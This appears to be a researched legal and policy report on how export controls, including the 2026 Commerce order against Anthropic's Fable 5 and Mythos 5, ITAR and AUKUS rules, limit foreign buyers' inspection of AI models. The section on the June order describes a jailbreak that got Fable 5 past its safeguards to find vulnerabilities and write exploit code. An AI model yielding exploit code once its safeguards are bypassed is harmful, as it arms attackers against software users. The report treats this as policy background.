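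The rule also included a new foreign direct product rule, which covered model weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. In practice, this meant most of the world's large training clusters. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* also describes a warning to US cloud companies to watch for possible diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then gave the subsidiary the weights.

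These requirements never bound anyone in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Commerce published two versions of the announcement, one describing the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect a year later. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Until November 2026, developers therefore faced a published licence requirement that the government had said it would not enforce.

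The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed entry 4E091 and several licence exceptions. Descriptions from earlier in 2026, including Miller & Chevalier's, correctly reported that the Diffusion Rule had not yet been formally rescinded, but they are now out of date. The new rule is interim and is in force while the Bureau takes comments until 19 January 2027.

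The EAR can still apply to model weights after the removal of 4E091, the entry that expressly required a worldwide licence for them. Exporters now have to use the general tests. The Bureau could add another entry quickly. Mayer Brown suggests one route, the holding category 0Y521, which would let the Bureau publish technical limits for the models that concern it instead of dealing with developers one at a time.

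### Remote use

Most foreign customers use a model through an API, and for years the Bureau did not regard such remote use as an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that providing computing power through a cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let foreigners use software on a US server if they could not download it and did not receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown also counts a 2011 opinion and reports that industry relied widely on all three, which were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026.

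Remote use is not treated as an export because the software stays where it is and only the results travel. When a ministry asks a hosted model to summarise a file, it receives the summary, and the weights remain in the data centre. This is awkward for verification, because the ministry can send the model a million questions without an export taking place, but reading the source code counts as a release.

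The opinions are harder to apply to the kinds of access between these two. If the ministry fine-tunes a model through an API, the weights change but never leave the developer's computers, so the older reasoning probably still holds. The answer is less clear if the ministry reads the model's activations, even if the seller reveals only a single layer. A lawyer would have to decide whether the activations reveal technology about the model or are another kind of output. The last of the three opinions dates from 2014, well before anyone was negotiating over such requests.

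In the June 2026 order, Commerce departed from this position by treating access through an API as a release. Mayer Brown called this novel and pointed to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, as evidence that the Bureau lacked the power. The bill would add remote access to the activities the Bureau can control. CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to its banking committee and has not passed it.

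The argument from the bill has some force, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power the Bureau already had, but it is not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote does not decide what an earlier statute means. The bill also would not restrict the ministry by itself. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes it as allowing Commerce to regulate remote access through licences, so the Bureau would still have to decide which models and users would need a licence.

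The rule of November 2026 regulates one form of remote access, the use of computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 of them. Linked data centres count together, and a centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence at that point.

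Here the licence requirement applies to the export or transfer of the chips, though its purpose is to limit what remote customers can do with them. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the older position but does not entirely overturn it. The rule does not settle whether an ordinary query to a hosted model is an export, and it is not aimed at customers such as allied ministries.

US rules could still affect where the ministry runs a model. The Bureau now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies based in the United States are excluded if they meet reporting requirements. A ministry in Thailand, a US treaty ally, might need a US licence for the chips to run a model even if it obtained the weights without difficulty. The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because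 an executive order replaced the term "AI", so a buyer who searches it for "AI" will miss most of the relevant text.

### Tests in Europe and China

A buyer could look for a supplier outside the United States, but other exporting states have their own controls. The European Union's dual-use list draws heavily on the Wassenaar Arrangement and uses the same tests of "required" technology and "specially designed" software. Like the US rules, EU rules cover intangible transfers, so making listed technology available online to someone outside the EU counts as an export. But most listed items can move freely between member states, so a French ministry would usually face fewer legal obstacles to inspecting a German model than an American one.

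The shared wording can still produce different results because, as SIPRI notes, states differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed". SIPRI also notes that states struggle to detect intangible transfers. Detecting an unlicensed transfer of a model may require a specialised audit with digital forensics. Under the common standards, catch-all controls apply to unlisted software and technology for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These controls would not normally cover exports to an allied ministry that processes case files. Brockmann suggests adding entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical limits that would make models and training data easier to classify.

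China controls some AI technologies more directly, by listing them in a government catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added several AI technologies to the restricted part of the catalogue, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. At the time, the US government was pressing for a sale of TikTok, an app that depends on its recommendation system. Because the catalogue names the technology itself, an exporter does not have to work out whether the technology is "required" for some listed machine. A Chinese supplier might therefore need permission to explain to a foreign buyer how a recommendation system works, even if the buyer's purpose is entirely civilian.

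### The ministry's three requests

Suppose the ministry in Example A is in an allied country that is not one of the five countries with new chip restrictions, and its supplier has received no is-informed letter. The ministry wants to keep querying the model, run a copy on its own servers, and read the documents from training.

The queries are the easiest case. The model is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, but under the older opinions the ministry's use of it is not an export. The seller should still consider the content of the answers, because one condition of those opinions was that the user received no controlled technology, and a model asked to analyse a security flaw might produce working attack code. The risk is small for ordinary summaries and code reviews. The larger uncertainty is whether Commerce will again treat access itself as a release, which the ministry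 cannot rule out by using the model carefully.

Installing the weights on the ministry's servers is an export, and the exclusion for public material does not apply because the weights are unpublished. Because 4E091 is gone, they are probably EAR99, and the seller would probably need no licence to send them to an allied civilian ministry. This is surprisingly permissive, since weights were the asset the Bureau tried hardest to protect in 2025. A cautious seller might still refuse, or ask the Bureau first, because Commerce showed in June 2026 that it could impose a licence requirement on a particular model by letter. The weights would remain subject to US rules after delivery, so the ministry would have to check those rules again before it moved the model to another country or let a foreign contractor examine it.

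The training documents need the most sorting. A list of websites used as data, or a guide for the people who rated the model's answers, is unlikely to be required for any listed item. A description of the training cluster might include controlled technology about advanced computers. Reports of the developer's safety tests can be more sensitive, because a useful account of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network may contain instructions for doing so. These reports are therefore among the records most likely to need a licence, although the ministry would learn the most about dangerous abilities from them.

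The developer could separate these files, remove the controlled details and share the rest. It could also ask the Bureau to formally classify a document before showing it to anyone. If the developer needs a licence, the ministry may have to wait, since Miller & Chevalier report that the Bureau's average speed in processing applications fell during 2025 and the first half of 2026.

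## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two US models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to a finished AI model for the first time. Its order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's most capable models to defend their own software.

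### Eighteen days in June

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the US Treasury Secretary, and that the government's order came after about 24 hours of scrambling.

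Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

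Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 therefore came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could name everyone who would receive it.

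A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, 9to5Mac reports, Anthropic promised to search both models for security risks, work out release procedures for later models with officials, and tell them about any malicious use it found. No published rule required these commitments, which Commerce negotiated after taking Anthropic's main product off the market.

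### The two legal grounds

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and both Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identify two provisions as its basis. Some press reports wrongly said that the order rested instead on 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The Harvard article adds that Commerce was unlikely to use 4E091 because it had abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, although the rule was still formally in effect.

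Lutnick's first ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which applies to any item subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the control list. The section, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the Bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. Military-intelligence end use is defined quite narrowly and covers work such as developing, operating or repairing military items in support of an armed service's intelligence organisation. The letter did not explain how Fable 5 would contribute to such work.

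This section is also unusually strict. The Bureau reviews licence applications under it with a presumption of denial, and the only licence exception covers certain transfers involving US government agencies. The exception for friendly governments would therefore not have helped the ministry in Example A. Its supplier could have applied for a licence, but would probably have been refused.

The second ground was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It tells Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The text on FindLaw expressly lets Commerce do this on an interim basis by notifying a single exporter that it needs a licence. This fits Lutnick's letter well, but the power applies only to technology the government has already identified under an earlier part of the section. That part, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, calls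 for a regular process involving Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the required process before it acted and, if not, what entitled it to skip the process. They also asked for the factual basis of the claim about military intelligence. Commerce might answer that identifying a broad category of AI in advance is enough. If it had identified neither the category nor the model, the second ground looks weak.

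### What was new

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, which a customer who only sends questions never receives. If the controlled item is the whole model, it is easier to argue that letting someone use it amounts to transferring it. Mayer Brown sees a gap in this theory because the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not name anything for which Fable 5 was necessary.

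Commerce also treated remote access as an export, contrary to its own advisory opinions on cloud computing. Harvard Law Review explains why this is hard to reconcile with the EAR. A release has to reveal technology or source code, and the Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to reveal it. A person who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or code.

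The government's best reply is probably that selling answers gradually gives the model away if a rival can collect enough of them to train a copy (distillation). Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR do not count showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn a query into a release.

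The comparison is a good guide to the existing text but less so to the danger, because someone who distils a model can get much of its ability without recovering the original. Distillation takes a very large number of queries, so it might justify a limit on bulk use, but it does not explain why one foreign official should need a licence to ask a single question.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another legal theory, in which a model's individual answers count as technology. Working attack code might qualify, and the user plainly receives it, which avoids the dispute over whether access is a release. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written three days after the order, he called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. If answers count as technology, the ministry's case summaries would stay outside the rules, but some of its security work might fall inside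 them. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any kind of answer.

Anthropic had a possible defence, because the EAR exclude software that is already widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review describes this defence as plausible. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument about access, because if customers never receive the model, it is difficult to say that Anthropic has published it to them.

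### The dispute over the danger

The government had reason to worry about the underlying model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, and Amazon had found a way past at least one of them. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal theory, accepts that the public record gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence. According to Axios, the administration also says Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

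Anthropic disputes how much the jailbreak revealed. It reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, since the comparison models were available. The test shows that this jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do, but it doesn't rule out someone finding a worse one, and Anthropic concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

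Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler credited it to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Commerce has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's. The secrecy also makes it harder to rule out other explanations. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of a model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

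Many critics objected more to the breadth of the order than to the use of a letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, for example to chip companies about particular customers in China. This one covered every foreign person in the world. A defender could point out that a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade, since Chinese intelligence might open an account through a front company in France or Brazil. That is a good reason to check who customers are, but a much weaker reason to refuse a known ministry of an allied government.

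The order would also have disrupted American laboratories if it had lasted. Some of the people who built and maintained the two models were foreign nationals, as Froman notes, and they too needed a licence, until 26 June for Mythos 5 and until 30 June for Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, overstate the effect when they conclude that a foreign-national ban locks out most engineers at leading US laboratories. They write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff there were born abroad, but many people born abroad are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the EAR do not treat as foreign persons.

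Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that none was required. State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but the Bureau does not necessarily consult them before it sends an is-informed letter. This may well be an accurate description of how the Bureau uses section 744.22, but it does not answer the House members' question about section 4817, which has its own process.

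Commerce also had not published a standard that a developer could meet. The House members asked what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted and who would decide. Rasser argues that the central failure is the lack of a trusted process, whether or not the government was right about the danger, because without one, a company's unchecked claims can determine what happens to another company's product. More than 120 security and technology professionals similarly asked for a new process in an open letter on 14 June, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

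### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, was an Anthropic customer and had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

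Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had raised broader questions about government authority. The judge never ruled on those questions, so Commerce could send a similar letter to any developer, and a court would have to consider the theory from the beginning. Legion's experience also suggests that such orders are hard to challenge, since Commerce withdrew this one a week after the company sued.

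### Who could still test the models

The order made no exception for governments that wanted to study the models rather than use them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. On 16 June, Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) described the EU as still seeking access to study what the model could do. No European bank had access to Mythos either, although banks were among the likely targets of an attacker with access.

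Safety institutes outside the United States also lost access, according to Chatham House. Before the launch, Anthropic's consent was enough for AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards. After 12 June, Anthropic also needed a licence to let AISI continue, because the institute's staff were foreign persons. AISI had some of the best knowledge of those safeguards but could not check whether the Amazon jailbreak was as serious as the US government feared.

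Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many close allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in software. They were probably using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April, because Mythos 5 was only three days old. Lutnick's letter named only the two newer models, and Anthropic announced that access to all its others would continue. Organisations that had the Preview could therefore keep using it, but governments that had waited for Mythos 5 could use neither model.

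The exemption of 26 June did little for foreign governments, because every organisation that Anthropic described as approved was American. A German engineer at an approved US company could use Mythos 5, but the exemption did not give the German government access. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls four days later, it no longer needed an export licence to supply its international Glasswing partners, but it was still working with US officials before extending access to them.

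During the shutdown, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. A foreign buyer could read that statement but could not repeat the tests. The statement also came from the seller, and independent testers are supposed to replace that kind of assurance.

The product that came back on 1 July also differed from the original. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the user receives a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The ministry uses its model partly to look for security flaws, so more of that work might now go to a weaker model than the one it had approved. If the ministry had tested Fable 5 between 9 and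 12 June, it would have had to repeat at least the security tests.

### "Trusted partners" abroad and at home

G7 leaders were meeting in France four days after the order. Citing three unnamed diplomats, Reuters reports that delegates discussed a scheme with Lutnick to let a limited number of "trusted partners", which might have been countries or companies, use advanced US models despite the ban. One of the diplomats expected no statement on the matter. Two weeks later, Chatham House still wrote of attempts to negotiate a scheme and warned that it would deepen fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. By then Commerce had withdrawn the order, which removed the immediate need for an exemption.

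The phrase "trusted partners" also appears in US domestic policy. On 2 June, ten days before the order that cut off foreign users, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Just Security points out that the executive order expressly does not create mandatory licensing, and that the president could not lawfully have imposed it without authority from Congress.

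Developers soon had reasons to treat the framework as less than fully voluntary. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested the limit. Foreign customers had no access to the model at first, although Commerce had not announced any export control on it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), also published on 26 June, described the two cases as a system of involuntary approval. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path.

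The framework remains secret. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about membership of the trusted-partner programme, which US companies had become eager to join.

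It is therefore unknown whether the framework limits what a developer may show a foreign government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed this as unresolved in October, when the framework was still unpublished, along with which models it covers. The executive order is voluntary, so it alone does not forbid a developer from letting AISI or a ministry test a new model. But a developer that joins the framework may accept conditions that outsiders cannot read, and one that stays out still has Kessler's warning to consider. Either way, the company's safest course is to ask Washington before showing an unreleased model to an ally. The ministry can ask its supplier whether any such conditions exist, but the supplier may not be free to answer.

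## How US arms rules limit what a foreign customer may see

The June 2026 order was based on the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items, which probably do not cover the drone in Example B. If the drone's target-recognition model is a defence article, the State Department's arms rules, the ITAR, apply instead. These restrict a buyer who wants to examine a system more tightly, because they control an engineer's help as well as files and equipment. British and Australian buyers have been exempt from much of the licensing since September 2024, so what an army can find out depends heavily on which allied country it belongs to.

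### When a model is a defence article

US law lets the President designate defence articles and services, and the President has delegated this power to the Secretary of State (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The designated items make up the US Munitions List. According to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), an August rule on protective equipment for aircraft, the list should contain items that provide "a critical military or intelligence advantage" and weapons with an inherently military function.

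Most entries on the US Munitions List name hardware, such as aircraft, missiles and fire-control systems. An AI model usually falls under the ITAR because of its connection with such hardware, and the test is often whether it was "specially designed". An item meets the test if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that the entry describes. Software made for use in a defence article can also meet the test, with exceptions such as software that its developer intended from the start for civilian products as well.

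The August rule shows how State applies the "specially designed" test. Some companies modify civilian aircraft to carry missile-warning sensors and infrared jammers. State considered these aircraft specially designed even without the equipment on board, because they had been modified to carry it. The rule took many of them off the list because the equipment only protects the aircraft. Under State's reasoning about modifications, a general vision model that a company retrains to pick targets for a weapon could be a defence article before anyone loads it onto a drone.

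The ITAR treat software directly related to a defence article as technical data, and the State Department confirmed in the Federal Register (2024) that technical data are defence articles. Some entries also name software. Category XI(b), for example, covers electronics for intelligence work, and the department has extended until August 2028 the wording that includes software for analysing what such systems collect.

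For model weights and training data, exporters have to rely on lawyers' readings. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* starts from the definition of technical data, which covers information required to design, produce, operate, test or modify a defence article. On the firm's reading, this may include weights that reflect a controlled system's characteristics and training data that contain its performance limits or targeting parameters. The reading is plausible, because the definition depends on what the information is for, not on the type of file. It is also a problem for the army, because the definition covers the information its testers would ask for.

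The firm also suggests that an algorithm may be controlled if it "materially contributes to weapons deployment capability". This is looser than the legal test, which requires a link to something on the list. A developer can ask State to decide whether an item belongs under the ITAR by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. State describes the requests that informed its August rule as confidential, so a buyer may be unable to find out how it has treated similar models.

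The ITAR is stricter than the Commerce Department's rules, the EAR, in two ways. A developer can take unpublished test logs outside the EAR by posting them online, but Friling Law warns that improperly disclosing ITAR data may itself be a violation. A defence article also remains subject to the ITAR when it is built into a civilian product. If a British manufacturer built the US model into its own drone, it would still need the State Department's permission to send that drone to most other countries.

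### When help needs approval

A defence service is assistance to a foreign person with a defence article, from its design and testing to its repair and use. A US company that provides one usually needs a technical assistance agreement, which is a contract that the State Department has approved.

The State Department applies the term "defence service" broadly. Under the reasoning in its August rule, an American mechanic who helps a foreign customer repair ordinary brakes performs a defence service if the brakes are on an aircraft on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department controls the brakes themselves, but the repair keeps the aircraft flying. In Example B, an engineer who helps the army recalibrate a commercial camera could also be performing a defence service if the drone is on the list.

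The rules can apply even when the American reveals no data. In comments on the exemption for Britain and Australia, a company asked about an Australian defence department that hires US advisers to work on a classified intelligence system. The Australians would supply all the information, and the advisers would export no hardware, software or technical data. The State Department replied in the Federal Register (2025) that classified services for such a system still need separate approval, because it also wants to control how foreigners use American expertise. It added that a service does not become classified merely because the advisers work with classified information.

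The army would run into this rule as soon as it found a fault. If its tests showed that the model misses vehicles under camouflage nets, it might send the pictures to the supplier in the United States, and an engineer there might suggest a different threshold. That suggestion is assistance with a defence article, even if it is only one sentence long. Friling Law gives video calls and whiteboard sessions as examples of the same risk.

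The army has good reason to train its own testers, because its engineers do not perform a US defence service when they test the delivered drone without American help. They may still need permission to pass on US technical data. The army should also ask the supplier for a technical assistance agreement that covers, from the start, explaining test failures as well as installation and training.

These limits may change. In July 2024 the State Department (2024) proposed a revised definition of defence service that would clarify some existing controls and add new ones. On 1 October 2026 it proposed removing items from the Munitions List, rewriting definitions and adding a licensing exemption, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Comments on that proposal closed on 30 November.

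### Buying from the company or from the US government

A foreign army can buy American weapons in two main ways. In a direct commercial sale, it signs a contract with the US company, which obtains any export licences. In a Foreign Military Sale, it buys from the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) explains that the ITAR do not apply to Foreign Military Sales. US officials still decide what the buyer gets, however. A Defense Department agency manages the risks of transferring military technology, and Congress can review large sales of both kinds.

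A commercial contract gives the army more room to bargain. It can ask for labelled test images, records of training, days with the supplier's engineers, and the right to bring in an outside evaluator. The ITAR applies to each of these requests, and the supplier can refuse any of them to protect its secrets.

In a Foreign Military Sale, the army sends its requests to US officials, who reply with a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. If US forces use the same drone, the Defense Department may have trial results that the army can request, for example for its own legal review of the weapon. But the army has no contract with the developer, so it depends on the US government to obtain the evidence and agree to release it. Neither route gives the buyer a right to the weights or the training records.

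The army may also be unable to choose how it buys, since the Congressional Research Service notes that US rules may allow only Foreign Military Sales for some sensitive items. It could instead join a weapon's development under a cooperation agreement between governments. Such agreements can cover research, testing and production, and the ITAR exempt transfers made under them from licensing. As a partner, the army could ask for evidence while the designers can still act on it, but it would have to commit long before there is a finished product to test.

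### Equipment built to resist inspection

An enemy that recovers a crashed drone has the same hardware as the army that bought it. If the enemy could copy the model's weights from the drone, it could compute gradients and use them to search for a paint pattern that hides its tanks from the model. It could also build its own version of the system.

The US Defense Department uses anti-tamper measures to prevent or delay attempts to copy a weapon's critical technology, alter it or develop countermeasures. The measures apply to both American and export versions. A designer might encrypt an AI model's weights, store the key in a protected chip, and make the chip erase the key when someone opens the case.

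The army's engineers would examine the model in much the same way as an enemy would. They want to read the weights and compute gradients, and they need a readable file to check its hash. A lock that prevents an enemy from extracting the weights from a captured drone also prevents these checks. The army can still test the drone's behavior by flying it, or by feeding it recorded images if the supplier provides a connection for that, but such tests are poor at finding a backdoor.

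Anti-tamper protection can also make an export easier to approve. State's August rule lets civilian aircraft travel more freely with missile-warning equipment and jammers on board, but only if the equipment has specified anti-tamper protection. A seller who wants quick approval therefore has a reason to lock the product, whatever the buyer would prefer. The rule does not let anyone release technical data about the equipment or remove it from the aircraft.

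The best time for the army to negotiate access is before delivery. It could ask to examine an unlocked copy at the supplier's premises and then receive only locked drones, but it would still need some proof that those drones contained the model it had examined. The examination would also need a licence or an exemption, because it would release technical data. Encrypting the data would not avoid this requirement. Section 120.54 of the ITAR lets companies send suitably encrypted technical data abroad without a licence, but giving the army access to the data in readable form is controlled.

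### The AUKUS exemption

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. The State Department introduced section 126.7 of the ITAR in 2024 and finalised it on 30 December 2025. The section removes the licence requirement for many exports of defence articles and services among the three countries, even when the exports are not part of an AUKUS project.

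The supplier and the recipient must each be eligible. US companies qualify if they have registered with the State Department and are not barred from exporting. Private companies in Britain and Australia must become "Authorized Users", vetted by their own government and the US government. More than 700 had done so by the end of 2025. The final rule clarified that national government departments and agencies in both countries qualify without being on the list. The British army is therefore eligible, and AISI seems to be too, since it belongs to a national department. A private testing laboratory in Britain would have to join the list before the army could show it the supplier's data.

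The activity must take place within the physical territory of the three countries or be a transfer to it. Its value must be below the level that requires notifying Congress, and the State Department advises counting each shipment separately. The exemption also excludes foreign manufacture of the more sensitive weapons, classed as significant military equipment under the ITAR. The exporter must tell the recipient that the goods remain subject to US export law.

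The final rule added an exemption for defence articles that contractors need when they support the three countries' forces elsewhere. The exemption covers the movement of articles, which include technical data, but does not mention services. Suppose the British army tests the drone in the Norwegian winter because the supplier's training pictures contained little snow. If the supplier's engineers come to interpret the failures, neither exemption appears to cover their help.

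### What the exemption leaves out

Even an eligible supplier and recipient cannot use the exemption for anything on the Excluded Technology List. DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) confirms that the final rule did not amend this list, so the August 2024 version carried over into 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* (2025) lists the entries, and four groups of them matter most to a buyer who wants to verify an AI system.

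| Munitions List category | What still needs a licence or other approval |
|---|---|
| I to XX | Anti-tamper articles made to a Defense Department protection plan, if nobody has yet installed them in the equipment they protect; directly related technical data and services |
| I to XV, and XX | Items marked "MT", for the Missile Technology Control Regime, except certain drone flight-control systems; directly related technical data and services |
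| Several, including XI, XIII, XV and XVIII | Particular classified items, such as classified countermeasure equipment; classified technical data and services directly related to them |
| XXI | Everything, unless State's written decision on the item makes it eligible |

State confirmed that the anti-tamper entry does not exclude equipment with the protection already installed, whether a whole drone or a single component. A supplier can therefore send the British army a locked drone without a licence, but may need one to explain how the lock works. The entry applies only to protection developed under a Defense Department plan, so it does not apply when a company locks its model just to guard its trade secrets. State refused an industry request to extend the entry to other protection that the Defense Department had validated.

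The missile entry refers to a group of states that coordinate controls on missiles, rockets and drones, in particular those that can fly at least 300 kilometres. Two commenters asked the State Department to apply the entry to drones only as complete systems, and it declined. The supplier of a long-range drone would need a licence to provide data and help directly related to the aircraft. It would then have to decide whether its target-recognition records relate to the aircraft or to a separate targeting system without the MT mark.

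The State Department confirmed that companies may use the exemption for classified transfers, subject to the usual security rules, unless the item is on the list of excluded items. For a drone buyer, the list's entry on classified countermeasures could matter most, because it may cover evidence of how well the drone works under jamming.

Category XXI covers items that State decides to control even though they fit no other category. A new kind of military AI could end up there, and the exemption would then cover a British buyer's access to its technical data and related services only if State's decision specifically included them.

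The State Department's draft rule of May 2024 would have excluded source code from the licence exemption. In a concession to industry, the department dropped that exclusion from the version that took effect in September. British testers may therefore be able to read a supplier's source code without a licence if no other exclusion covers it.

Over three months, State checked licence requests for Britain and Australia against the list and found that it would have made about 18 per cent ineligible. DLA Piper describes this as "only 18 percent", and the figure is encouraging for ordinary trade. It is less useful for judging verification because it covers all kinds of equipment and does not count transfers that fail for other reasons, such as an unlisted recipient. State handled the excluded requests in 16.6 days on average. By law, it should normally decide within 30 days for work under a government-to-government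 agreement and within 45 days for other exports to Britain, Australia and Canada.

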